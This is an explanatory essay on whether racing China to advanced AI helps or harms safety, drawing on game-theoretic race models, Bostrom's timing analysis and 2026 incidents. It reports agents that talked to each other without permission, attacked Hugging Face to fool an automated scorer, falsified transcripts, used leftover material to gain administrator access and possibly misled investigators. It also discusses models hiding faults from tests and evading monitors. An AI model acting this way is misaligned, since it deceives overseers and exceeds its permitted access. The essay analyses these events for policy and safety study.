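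Several of Asia Society's contacts argued that American chip restrictions make Chinese AI less safe because they leave companies with less computing power for tests. Companies that want more chips have a reason to say this, and they decide how much of their computing power to use for tests. But if the argument is even partly right, a policy meant to give America more time for safety work makes Chinese AI less safe.

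American developers are better at preventing misuse. Anthropic cites tests by CAISI in which a DeepSeek model from 2025 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. When it assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.2, CAISI noted that the developer had reported no results on agent security, such as whether attackers can hijack the model while it carries out tasks. Chinese companies also release many capable models openly, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

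It is much harder to show that American developers are better prepared for loss of control. In July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded nine leading companies. None got better than a D+ for "existential safety", and six got an F. The institute also found that the safety frameworks of five American companies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also an American company's. Fear that criminals or terrorists will misuse AI is therefore a good reason to prefer an American leader, and a much stronger one than fear of loss of control.

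America's greater openness may matter more than its test results. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed security incidents involving their agents although no comprehensive federal law required it. Chinese companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but don't have to tell the public. Zhipu (now Z.ai) published a list of software flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model, then removed it and said that future findings would appear in state databases. American companies can withhold information too, but journalists, courts and former employees have more ways of finding out.

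### How racing could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman grant two assumptions that they think any argument for racing to superintelligence needs, then try to show that the same assumptions make the race disastrous. The first is that superintelligence would give the state that gets it first a military advantage so decisive that even nuclear weapons would no longer deter it. Without such an advantage, coming second would be bearable. The second assumption is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. If they don't, the rival may not be racing at all.

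One danger of racing is war. A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to stop its rival's AI project while it still can. It might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stays limited. In one war game about a race to advanced AI, the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

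Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and America has no need to race either.
- America hides its project. This is unlikely to work, because China could monitor its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- China holds back from attacking because it thinks it can still win. But then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

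Spying makes the problem worse. If China can steal the research, an American project speeds up both countries, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

Suppose America gets through all this and builds superintelligence. A system that can defeat every other army can also defeat its owner's, so losing control of it would be at least as bad as losing the race. The assumption of a decisive advantage also makes loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep roughly level, so an advantage that large probably requires a very sudden jump in capability. Methods that controlled earlier systems might then fail on the new ones, and researchers would have little time to find replacements. (How speed affects alignment more generally is the subject of the next section.)

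If America does keep control, a few people will hold it, and they will have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that America has over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a successful project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

Given these three dangers, Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races.

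A state in this position needs little trust in its rival for restraint to be the better choice. Let p be the chance that its rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

The step from the dangers to these payoffs is the weakest in the argument. The result depends heavily on giving racing alone a value of 2. If a government values it at 9, it should hold back only when it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. If it values it at more than 10, it should race however much it trusts its rival, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. The right value depends on how likely war, loss of control and tyranny are, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on the likelihood of loss of control. They give good reasons to think that people who favour racing underestimate these dangers, but they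 don't show that the dangers outweigh the benefits of winning.

They even describe a case in which racing is rational. In it, America believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as an escape. Racing is then the smaller risk for America, though it puts all of humanity in danger. The case leaves out war and tyranny, which would count against racing, but it shows that whether racing is rational depends on the probabilities.

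The prediction of war is also uncertain. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Neither programme threatened to make every other country's deterrent useless, so we can't tell from these cases what a state would do about superintelligence. But the American decision shows that states sometimes accept a frightening new weapon in a rival's hands because they fear war more.

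Anthropic can reply that it rejects the first assumption, because it doesn't think the race has a finish line. If China doesn't expect to be permanently at America's mercy, it has much less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

But people who want democracies to lead also talk about decisive power. Anthropic hopes for an "overwhelming AI advantage" that would deter aggression, and Amodei thinks AI could matter even more than nuclear weapons. In 2024 he wrote of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who takes these statements seriously has the reason for alarm that Katzke and Futerman describe.

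The two arguments therefore support leads of different sizes. A lead of one to two years would leave more time for safety work, but it could convince China that it can't win, which would remove one of its reasons not to attack. A lead of a few weeks would let China keep hoping to win, but it would leave America no time for that work. An American government that wants a wide lead has to persuade China that it won't use that lead to destroy China's security, and talk of permanent superiority makes this harder.

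Supporters of racing may also reply that China will build superintelligence whatever America does. If so, the two states can't both hold back, and racing is the better choice under Katzke and Futerman's own payoffs. So far, though, there is little evidence that China is making an all-out push for superintelligence.

### Who would hold the power at home?

Anthropic's point about human enforcers also applies to democracies. Someone who wants to seize power in the United States needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and many of them would refuse. If AI systems did their work and followed orders, that protection would disappear.

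Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry that a head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer could also train secret loyalties into systems that the government later relies on, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI abilities to itself.

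A secret national project would make that last danger hard to avoid, because it would shut out many of the legislators, judges and journalists who normally keep a government in check. Katzke and Futerman think that a race would push America towards such a project, because it rewards speed and secrecy and leaves no room for public input. They see reasons to doubt that superintelligence is compatible with democratic control. If nobody can set effective limits on it, they write, the best case may be "enlightened despotism".

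Leaving the work to a few private companies spreads the power a little, but nobody elects companies. Amodei mentions the East India Company as a firm that took on the powers of a state, and he worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He proposes that each check the other. The government could block dangerous models, but only for the four risks he names and with protections against political favouritism. AI companies would separate power internally more than ordinary firms do. He cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. A body that a company sets up for itself is a weaker check than one required by law, and Amodei says the industry should look for stronger arrangements.

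Merging AI companies into one national project would end the commercial race between them, and with it one reason to skip safety tests. But it would also put their work under one chain of command and, as Katzke and Futerman point out, create a single target for an enemy. Keeping the companies separate preserves some balance between them but keeps the commercial pressure to hurry.

Amodei suggests four rules to limit what the state can do with AI:

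- Fully autonomous weapons must answer to courts and legislation as well as to senior officers. A judicial panel might hold an off switch, for example.
- Nobody may use such weapons inside the United States, including the police.
- The government may no longer buy Americans' data from private companies for mass analysis.
- Anyone facing a regulatory or legal action by the government has a right to AI at least as capable as the government uses against them.

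The rules on weapons deal with the main problem, because they provide a substitute for the soldier's ability to refuse an illegal order. But judges can't switch off a system they don't know exists, and an off switch is little use if the government can take it away from them.

The right to equally capable AI can also conflict with safety. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and wider access would have helped attackers as well as defenders. As models become more dangerous, developers have more reason to restrict them, which gives those with access a greater advantage.

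All four rules depend on the government acting in time, and Amodei complains that legislation moves far more slowly than AI. But unlike most safety measures, they barely slow AI development. A ban on using autonomous weapons at home, for example, doesn't delay any training runs. People who want America to lead for the sake of democracy could therefore adopt these rules first without giving up any of the lead. They also have good reason to hurry, since someone who already commands an AI army has little incentive to accept limits on it.

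A coalition of allies could spread the power more widely. In the one Amodei proposes, democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment, defend each other with AI and adopt safeguards like his four rules. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so allies would have no vote on what the United States builds. They could threaten to exclude an American government that broke the rules, but that threat would be weak if they relied on American models for their defence. If the United States gained a decisive advantage over every other state, that would include its allies. To prevent this, allies would need their own access to the best systems or a formal say in how those systems are used.

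Voters would have even less influence in a fast race. Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years, so a 12-month lead could begin and end without a national election. Voters can also judge only what they know about. Amodei describes public concern about AI as "democratic accountability working as it should", and that concern depends partly on companies disclosing incidents and test results. If America moved its most advanced AI into a secret project, most of this disclosure would stop, and American voters might know as little about their country's most powerful AI as Chinese citizens know about theirs.

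## How does faster development make alignment harder?

A lead gives a country time for safety work, but that time helps only if it makes AI systems safer. Speed could make alignment harder in four main ways. Developers have less time to study each new level of capability. They have a reason to move people and computing power from safety to capability, and to test less before they use or release a model. They also leave more of the research to AI systems whose work they can't fully check.

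### Fewer rounds of testing and repair

Developers have to do some alignment work in a fixed order. They train a model, look for faults, change the training, and then test whether the change removed a fault or just hid it. Hiring more people doesn't speed this up much, because nobody can test the new model until it has been trained.

Suppose that one round of testing and repair takes three months and removes a fifth of the remaining faults. If AI goes from its present abilities to superintelligence in 18 months, developers get six rounds, which leave about 26% of the original faults. If it takes 36 months, they get twelve rounds, which leave about 7%.

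The example leaves out faults that tests can't find. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Daniel Kokotajlo says that a model which understands its own situation might conceal a fault until it no longer needs to. If a tenth of all faults are like this, six rounds of testing leave 34% of faults and twelve leave 16%, and most of those left after twelve are hidden. Extra time still helps, but more rounds of the same tests would never find the hidden faults.

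The example also treats every round as equally useful. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in the growth of AI capabilities, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI systems are clever enough to help with alignment. It warns that some simple ways of slowing down, such as holding research to a fixed share of a company's computing power, add most of the extra time while capabilities are still low. Twelve rounds might therefore be little better than six if the extra ones all come early.

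A stronger model can also bring new faults. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its agents probably began to communicate without permission because it had trained models to work in teams. Kokotajlo expects developers to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some training runs with a different design. He thinks these restarts will add up to more than a few months, and probably more than a year. But AI tools might shorten each round, so that developers could fit more than six into 18 months.

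### Less effort and shorter tests

According to the AI Futures Project, some alignment research needs a lot of computing power, and monitoring a finished model can too. Chips that do this work can't train a stronger model at the same time. Kokotajlo compares this use of computing power to the expense of putting seat belts in a car. He adds that it can also cause delays, because the training run may have to last longer.

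IFP, an American think tank, worries that competition will push companies to invest in capability instead of better monitoring and control. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment and put much more computing power into monitoring. It said its response came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", so the same people and chips could evidently be used for either frontier research or safety work. But a fast-growing company can expand both at once, and alignment suffers when safety work grows more slowly than the problems it has to solve.

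Hurried testing is a more direct danger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models a safety test that a dangerous system can pass by luck. A system with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe passes half the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time. If a company thinks its new system is equally likely to be either, one pass lowers the chance that it has the more dangerous system from 50% to 36%. A company with a deadline might stop testing there, although three passes would lower the chance to 15% if the tests are independent.

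A model can do damage before its release. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Companies therefore need to test a model before they use it themselves, when no customers are watching and a rival may be close behind.

### When AI systems do the research

IFP says automated AI research could bring harmful abilities sooner, giving defenders less time to prepare, and could also reduce human oversight. In the most worrying scenarios, jumps in ability like the one that came with Anthropic's Mythos models would happen every week or even every day. A three-month round of testing would then be out of date long before it finished.

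A flawed model could also shape its successor by accident, for example by writing tests with the same blind spots as its own training. The AI Futures Project worries that a capable enough model could go further, sabotaging research and aligning the next model to itself instead of to people. Each new training run normally gives developers another chance to get alignment right, but they may lose that chance without noticing if the old model controls the run.

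One model's misconduct has already helped another. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an OpenAI model in a separate test found security material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to get administrator access. That model wasn't doing AI research, but the case shows how a problem can spread between systems when nobody cleans up after the first one.

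People also understand less of the work when AI systems do it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had this problem when they examined the Hugging Face attack. Two work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

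Yet they say they couldn't have finished in time without AI. Developers who automate their research will often face the same choice between checking the work slowly and trusting it unchecked.

There is little evidence so far that automation has made AI progress faster. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models above the earlier trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP adds that even full automation might only keep the present trend going. Weaker oversight would still be a danger in that case, because AI systems can do research that nobody checks whether or not progress speeds up.

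### Did haste cause the incidents of 2026?

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best documented of the year's incidents. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from each other, but they found a way to exchange messages through an internal system. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks they couldn't complete in the required way, and they seem to have gone to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the automated scorer.

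OpenAI had some warning in late May, when one of its teams noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal system, and the security team then closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the system. The tests resumed within days. But the leaders handling the repair didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, so the repair missed the most important fault, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

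OpenAI attributes the incident to training that had reinforced cheating, agents that rarely gave up on impossible tasks, missing safeguards and a slow response to early signs. It does not list haste as a cause. It says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but no such monitoring covered these tests. OpenAI used weaker safeguards in the tests than in its products because it wanted to learn what the models could do, and a slower company might have done the same.

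The best evidence of haste is The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published in September. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no security measures. An OpenAI spokesman said the company was committed to safety and took such concerns seriously.

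If this account is right, a deadline was part of the reason OpenAI lacked the kind of safeguard that it now says would have caught the attack. That is still an inference, because a release date doesn't directly explain weak monitoring of a model that was never meant for release, and OpenAI might have neglected the problem even with another six months.

Wijk and colleagues can't settle the matter, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well the safeguards worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry would need, among other things, to run the models, search their training data and interview staff. To find out whether haste played a part, investigators would also need records of who set the schedule and what they gave up to meet it.

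Comparing companies doesn't help much either. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked outside systems, but OpenAI has had the most known incidents. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that this was "in some sense" an OpenAI-specific problem, which he blamed on bad security and sloppy training, though he added that the other companies weren't much better. If management explains part of the difference, a company could become safer without slowing down much.

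Anthropic disclosed its own cases in July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces them to tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly, some as early as April. Haste is a plausible cause, because people make more such mistakes when they hurry, but the disclosure doesn't establish it, and people also make these mistakes when they have plenty of time.

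OpenAI has also found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI's response to the July attack relies heavily on reading what models write as they reason. If that writing becomes less informative, developers will need other ways to find faults, which will take time to develop. The finding doesn't show whether a slower company would have avoided the problem.

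By November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models had become too powerful to release safely, according to an Axios report that cited more than two dozen sources (relayed in Marcus, 2026, *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*). Their view suggests that safety work has fallen behind capability, though Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, allows that some of the alarm may be publicity.

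All these incidents happened at companies that compete mainly with other American companies. They show that developers can lose track of what their systems are doing, and one provides some evidence that a deadline made this worse. None shows that rivalry with China caused the pressure, or that a government project would have behaved the same way.

### Can stronger models do the alignment work?

Supporters of speed have a good reply to the worry that faster development leaves less time for alignment work. If stronger AI systems are the best tools for that work, slowing development also delays the tools.

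In Bostrom's model, safety researchers have to practise on weaker systems until advanced AI exists, and they can't be sure their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with their work. He assumes that safety then improves very fast for some weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year. After that, progress falls back to its earlier pace, and after several more years it becomes very slow. On these assumptions, it is often best to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

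Early results from automated safety research are encouraging. IFP cites an Anthropic project in which AI models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. Anthropic also reported in August that its automated researchers had mitigated all ten failures they targeted.

Somebody had already identified these problems, and there was a way to tell whether an answer was good. The hardest alignment problems are failures that nobody has noticed, or that a model is hiding. An AI researcher might find those too, but people would need a way to know whether it was reporting them honestly. The trouble that Wijk and colleagues had with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that we don't yet have one.

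Kokotajlo accepts much of the argument. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the alignment research. He thinks a few years might be enough if a vast number of AIs did it, provided they were aligned, didn't deceive anyone and thought a hundred times as fast as people. Both sides therefore agree that AI should do much of the work, but they disagree about how hard it will be to get the first trustworthy AI researchers, and whether a developer in a hurry would notice if it had failed to do so.

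### Could a pause make later progress more abrupt?

Computing power keeps growing while developers hold back. Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement to slow down collapsed, companies might restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. They would then pass through the dangerous levels of capability faster than if they had never slowed down. A two-year slowdown could therefore leave developers with fewer rounds of testing at those levels.

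Companies can also prepare during a pause. The AI Futures Project expects that some would stockpile training data, and that people would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. Requiring companies to use their computing power to serve customers would slow research for as long as the rule lasted, but they would still have the chips when it ended.

This is a strong objection to a pause that could end suddenly, but it is weaker against a slowdown that ends in stages. If a government let companies use the additional chips for research a little at a time, progress wouldn't have to jump. In case the agreement collapses suddenly, Kokotajlo wants countries to destroy the data centres built since it was made, so that a new race would start from roughly where the old one stopped. A country that feared its rival was cheating might not want to do this.

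### What delay costs people alive now

Advanced AI might also save lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that aligned superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes people would live 40 more years on average without it and 1,400 with it, unless it kills everyone at once. If x is the chance that it does, building it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when the risk is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only raised the 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

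Few people propose never building advanced AI, so Bostrom's conclusions about delaying it are more relevant, and they are less extreme. In his models, it is usually best to go ahead at once when the initial risk is low. When the risk is higher, waiting makes sense, typically for less than ten years. The models recommend the longest waits when safety improves at a moderate to slow pace, because fast progress soon makes the system safe and very slow progress makes waiting pointless.

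A rough version of the calculation shows when another year of safety work is worth the delay. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, so about 2.5% die each year. Suppose a year of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. A given person has an 80% chance of benefiting if we go ahead now and about an 83% chance (97.5% × 85%) if we wait, so waiting is better. If the year would only cut the risk from 3% to 2%, waiting lowers the chance from 97% to about 96%.

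The assumed death rate is high for the next few years. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of everyone alive. At that rate, even the cut from 3% to 2% would just about justify a year's wait. So Bostrom's argument is stronger against an indefinite ban than against a delay of a year or two that makes AI safer.

The models also count only people alive today. Bostrom notes that earlier work, which gave weight to future generations, could justify even very long delays if they lowered the risk of extinction. When he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warned that it leaves out other factors that matter to the best timing overall. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. This reading gives too little weight to the pause that Bostrom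 recommends once a developer has reached advanced AI. But the pause is also the hardest part of his proposal to carry out, because the developer would have to wait when its competitors had most reason to hurry.

### When extra time helps

Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both think that extra time is most valuable once AI systems are strong enough to reveal the important problems and help solve them. Slowing down earlier has fewer benefits, though the AI Futures Project thinks it can be worthwhile if a company can't stop others from stealing or copying its models.

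A developer can also slow down too late. Once a model can hide its faults or interfere with research, tests become less reliable and its help with alignment may make things worse. Nobody knows exactly when that will happen, but the July agents had some of the necessary abilities. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These were small experiments, and the aim was to fool an automated scorer, not people. Still, a developer that waits for clear proof of deception before slowing down may already depend on records its models can alter.

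Extra time also has to go to people who can use it. If OpenAI had waited another month before restarting its tests in July, the security team might have spent that month closing the same weaknesses. The delay would have helped much more if the team that saw the messages in May had explained what they meant, and if somebody had then had the authority to keep the tests switched off. Bostrom similarly argues that safety tests are of little use if a bad result can't change the decision to deploy.

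The time needed depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If it is easy, a few weeks of careful testing may be enough. If it requires new methods, a six-month delay might produce a better description of the problem but no solution. Extra months make the most difference in the intermediate case, where developers can find most faults and know how to fix them but need several rounds of testing and repair.

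## When does rivalry make states cut corners on safety?

A government may deny its developers more time, even when it knows they need it, because a rival could use that time to get ahead. Whether it does so depends on what it would gain by racing and what it expects the rival to do.

Game theorists call an outcome stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is for both states to race, so even a sincere promise of restraint doesn't help. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing whoever races. In a trust game, such as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, joint restraint is also stable. Each state prefers it to any other outcome but fears being the only one to hold back, so good evidence of its rival's restraint is enough for it to hold back too.

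Katzke and Futerman chose their payoffs by judgement, as supporters of racing do. Formal models derive the payoffs from more basic quantities, such as the size of the lead and the harm from a catastrophe, so they can show what would turn one game into the other.

### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first advanced AI, and much of the later work builds on this model. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

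Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins safely if e is 0, but thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D and keeps safety s. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D, since that is the chance that its AI is safe. Accepting defeat is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore accepts defeat as long as

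s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

So the leader can keep a safety level of at most D/e, or full safety if D/e is above 1. If D = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader keeps a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e falls to 0.4 and the lead stays the same, the safety level rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%.

This model measures capability and safety on the same scale, so D is the lead as a fraction of the extra work needed for full safety. If full safety took ten months of extra work, D = 0.3 would be a lead of three months. At maximum enmity, the leader can use only its lead for safety work. At lower enmity, it can do more safety work than that, because the follower would rather lose than win with a very dangerous system.

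*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that sharing the prize works like reducing enmity. In this version, the winner has promised part of its gains to good causes. If e is 1, the promised share is half, and the other teams value each donated dollar at 60 cents, the formula gives an effective enmity of 0.625. A leader with D = 0.3 can then keep a safety level of 0.48 instead of 0.3. The clause is meant for companies, which a court might hold to their promise, but a state that gained a decisive advantage could break it.

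The number of teams also affects the risk of disaster. When all capabilities are public, enmity is 1, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five. With more teams, the second-best team is usually closer in capability to the best.

D is always the gap between the leader and its nearest competitor, which for a leading American company is usually another American company. These companies may feel less enmity towards each other than towards a Chinese rival, which would help safety, but a national lead can't be used as D unless somebody makes the country's developers act as one team.

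### Why it can be dangerous to know where the rival stands

Armstrong and colleagues also compare the risk of disaster when teams know more or less about each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give a risk of 0% if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public.

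A team that knows nothing about capabilities has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point, but it also adds a point of risk to the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. These effects cancel out, so it has no reason to cut. When capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the follower is. In three cases out of four, the gap is too small for the leader to stay ahead with full safety, so it has to take risks. In the fourth case, it can stay ahead with full safety, but it would have chosen full safety without this information too.

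Private information can be riskier than public information. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, so that cutting corners matters more than skill, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability, 67% when everything is public, and 50% with no information.

Openness looks better in a later model, from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024). When states in the model learn about each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and drastically reduce safety to win. On balance, public information is less risky than private information, except when a small advantage in performance makes victory very likely. Armstrong and colleagues' result for high enmity falls under this exception, because in their model the highest score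 always wins, however small the margin.

States know a lot about each other's released models, but much less about the systems that companies keep for their own research. An agreement to slow down would probably require states to reveal some information about those systems. If the agreement then failed, each side would still know how close the other was.

### When a follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race between two states that can learn as it goes on. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version makes a state more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.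 The technology is safe at the highest level of knowledge, which gives a state that can bear to wait a reason to do so.

President Eisenhower faced this kind of trade-off when he authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. They could then respond even if they lost contact with him, but he knew somebody down the chain of command might do something foolish.

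In this model, winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1. Suppose, in a simplified version with a single round, that a follower is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys an immature system, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing anyway. Waiting is worth −e and deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.5e, so the follower deploys whenever e is above 0.2. If the system has only a 5% chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, the follower deploys only when e is above about 0.67.

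A follower is dangerous when it is hostile and fairly capable. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from an AI system it understands better, so the risk of disaster falls. In that case, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader. But if enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, it deploys nothing while it is behind, and the danger rises when it draws level. A policy that widens the gap could therefore make the race safer by discouraging the follower from deploying, or more dangerous by making it desperate.

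The leader may also take risks to finish the race first if it expects the follower to deploy something dangerous, because a disaster caused by the follower would harm the leader too.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states hold off, and they use only the weaker version if they draw level. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. (When several outcomes are stable, these figures assume that the states settle on the safest.)

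The same improvement is more likely to help when enmity is high, since hostile states would have deployed the dangerous version anyway. Large improvements help at any level of enmity. A partial fix is risky when states are still cautious. Stafford and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and a modest gain in reliability might persuade them to go ahead while much of the danger remained.

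### When rules help and when they only slow progress

A safety rule changes nothing if developers would be careful anyway. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, look for the conditions under which a rule does make a difference. In their evolutionary model, developers copy the behaviour of those who earn more. Careless developers work faster but may suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained.

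Suppose carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and nearly all the reward goes to whoever finishes first. If everyone is careless, everyone finishes sooner, and they come out ahead as a group if the chance of a setback, p, is below one third, because 1.5 × (1 − p) is then greater than 1.

But the approach that spreads is the one that benefits each developer individually. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer that avoids a setback gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one. When developers meet careful and careless rivals equally often, carelessness is more rewarding until p, the chance of a setback, reaches 78%.

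Rules are useful when the risk is between 33% and 78%, because in that range carelessness spreads even though everyone would be better off without it. Developers are careful without rules when the risk is above 78%, and rules only slow progress when it is below 33%.

These percentages would be absurd as limits on the risk of losing control of AI. Few people would accept a one-in-three chance of a worldwide catastrophe to get advanced AI 1.5 times as fast. The limits are so high because the worst outcome in the model is that developers lose their winnings. Having the developers share the setback leaves the zones unchanged, and the model still omits harm to people outside the race, which may be reasonable for a failed product.

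### When a state would pause out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. It assumes that the harm from a catastrophe would far outweigh the benefit of winning the race. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. Its formulas are in an appendix, so readers can check what follows from them.

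Two states each choose to race or to pause. Four quantities determine the payoffs:

- The lead, on the same scale as safety.
- The winner's advantage, W, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- The cost of a catastrophe, C, compared with the value of a safe win, which is 1.
- Uncertainty about the technology. When it is low, a small advantage makes victory almost certain, and when it is high, either side might win.

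If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If a state that pauses wins, there is none. (Pausing here means working with maximum precautions, so a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first.)

Take two states that are exactly level, with W = 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it gains 0.15 by skipping precautions, and its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/0.1)), or about 82%. (Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity.) A state's average payoffs are then:

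| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.500 | 0.182 − 0.123C |
| Race | 0.695 − 0.123C | 0.425 − 0.150C |

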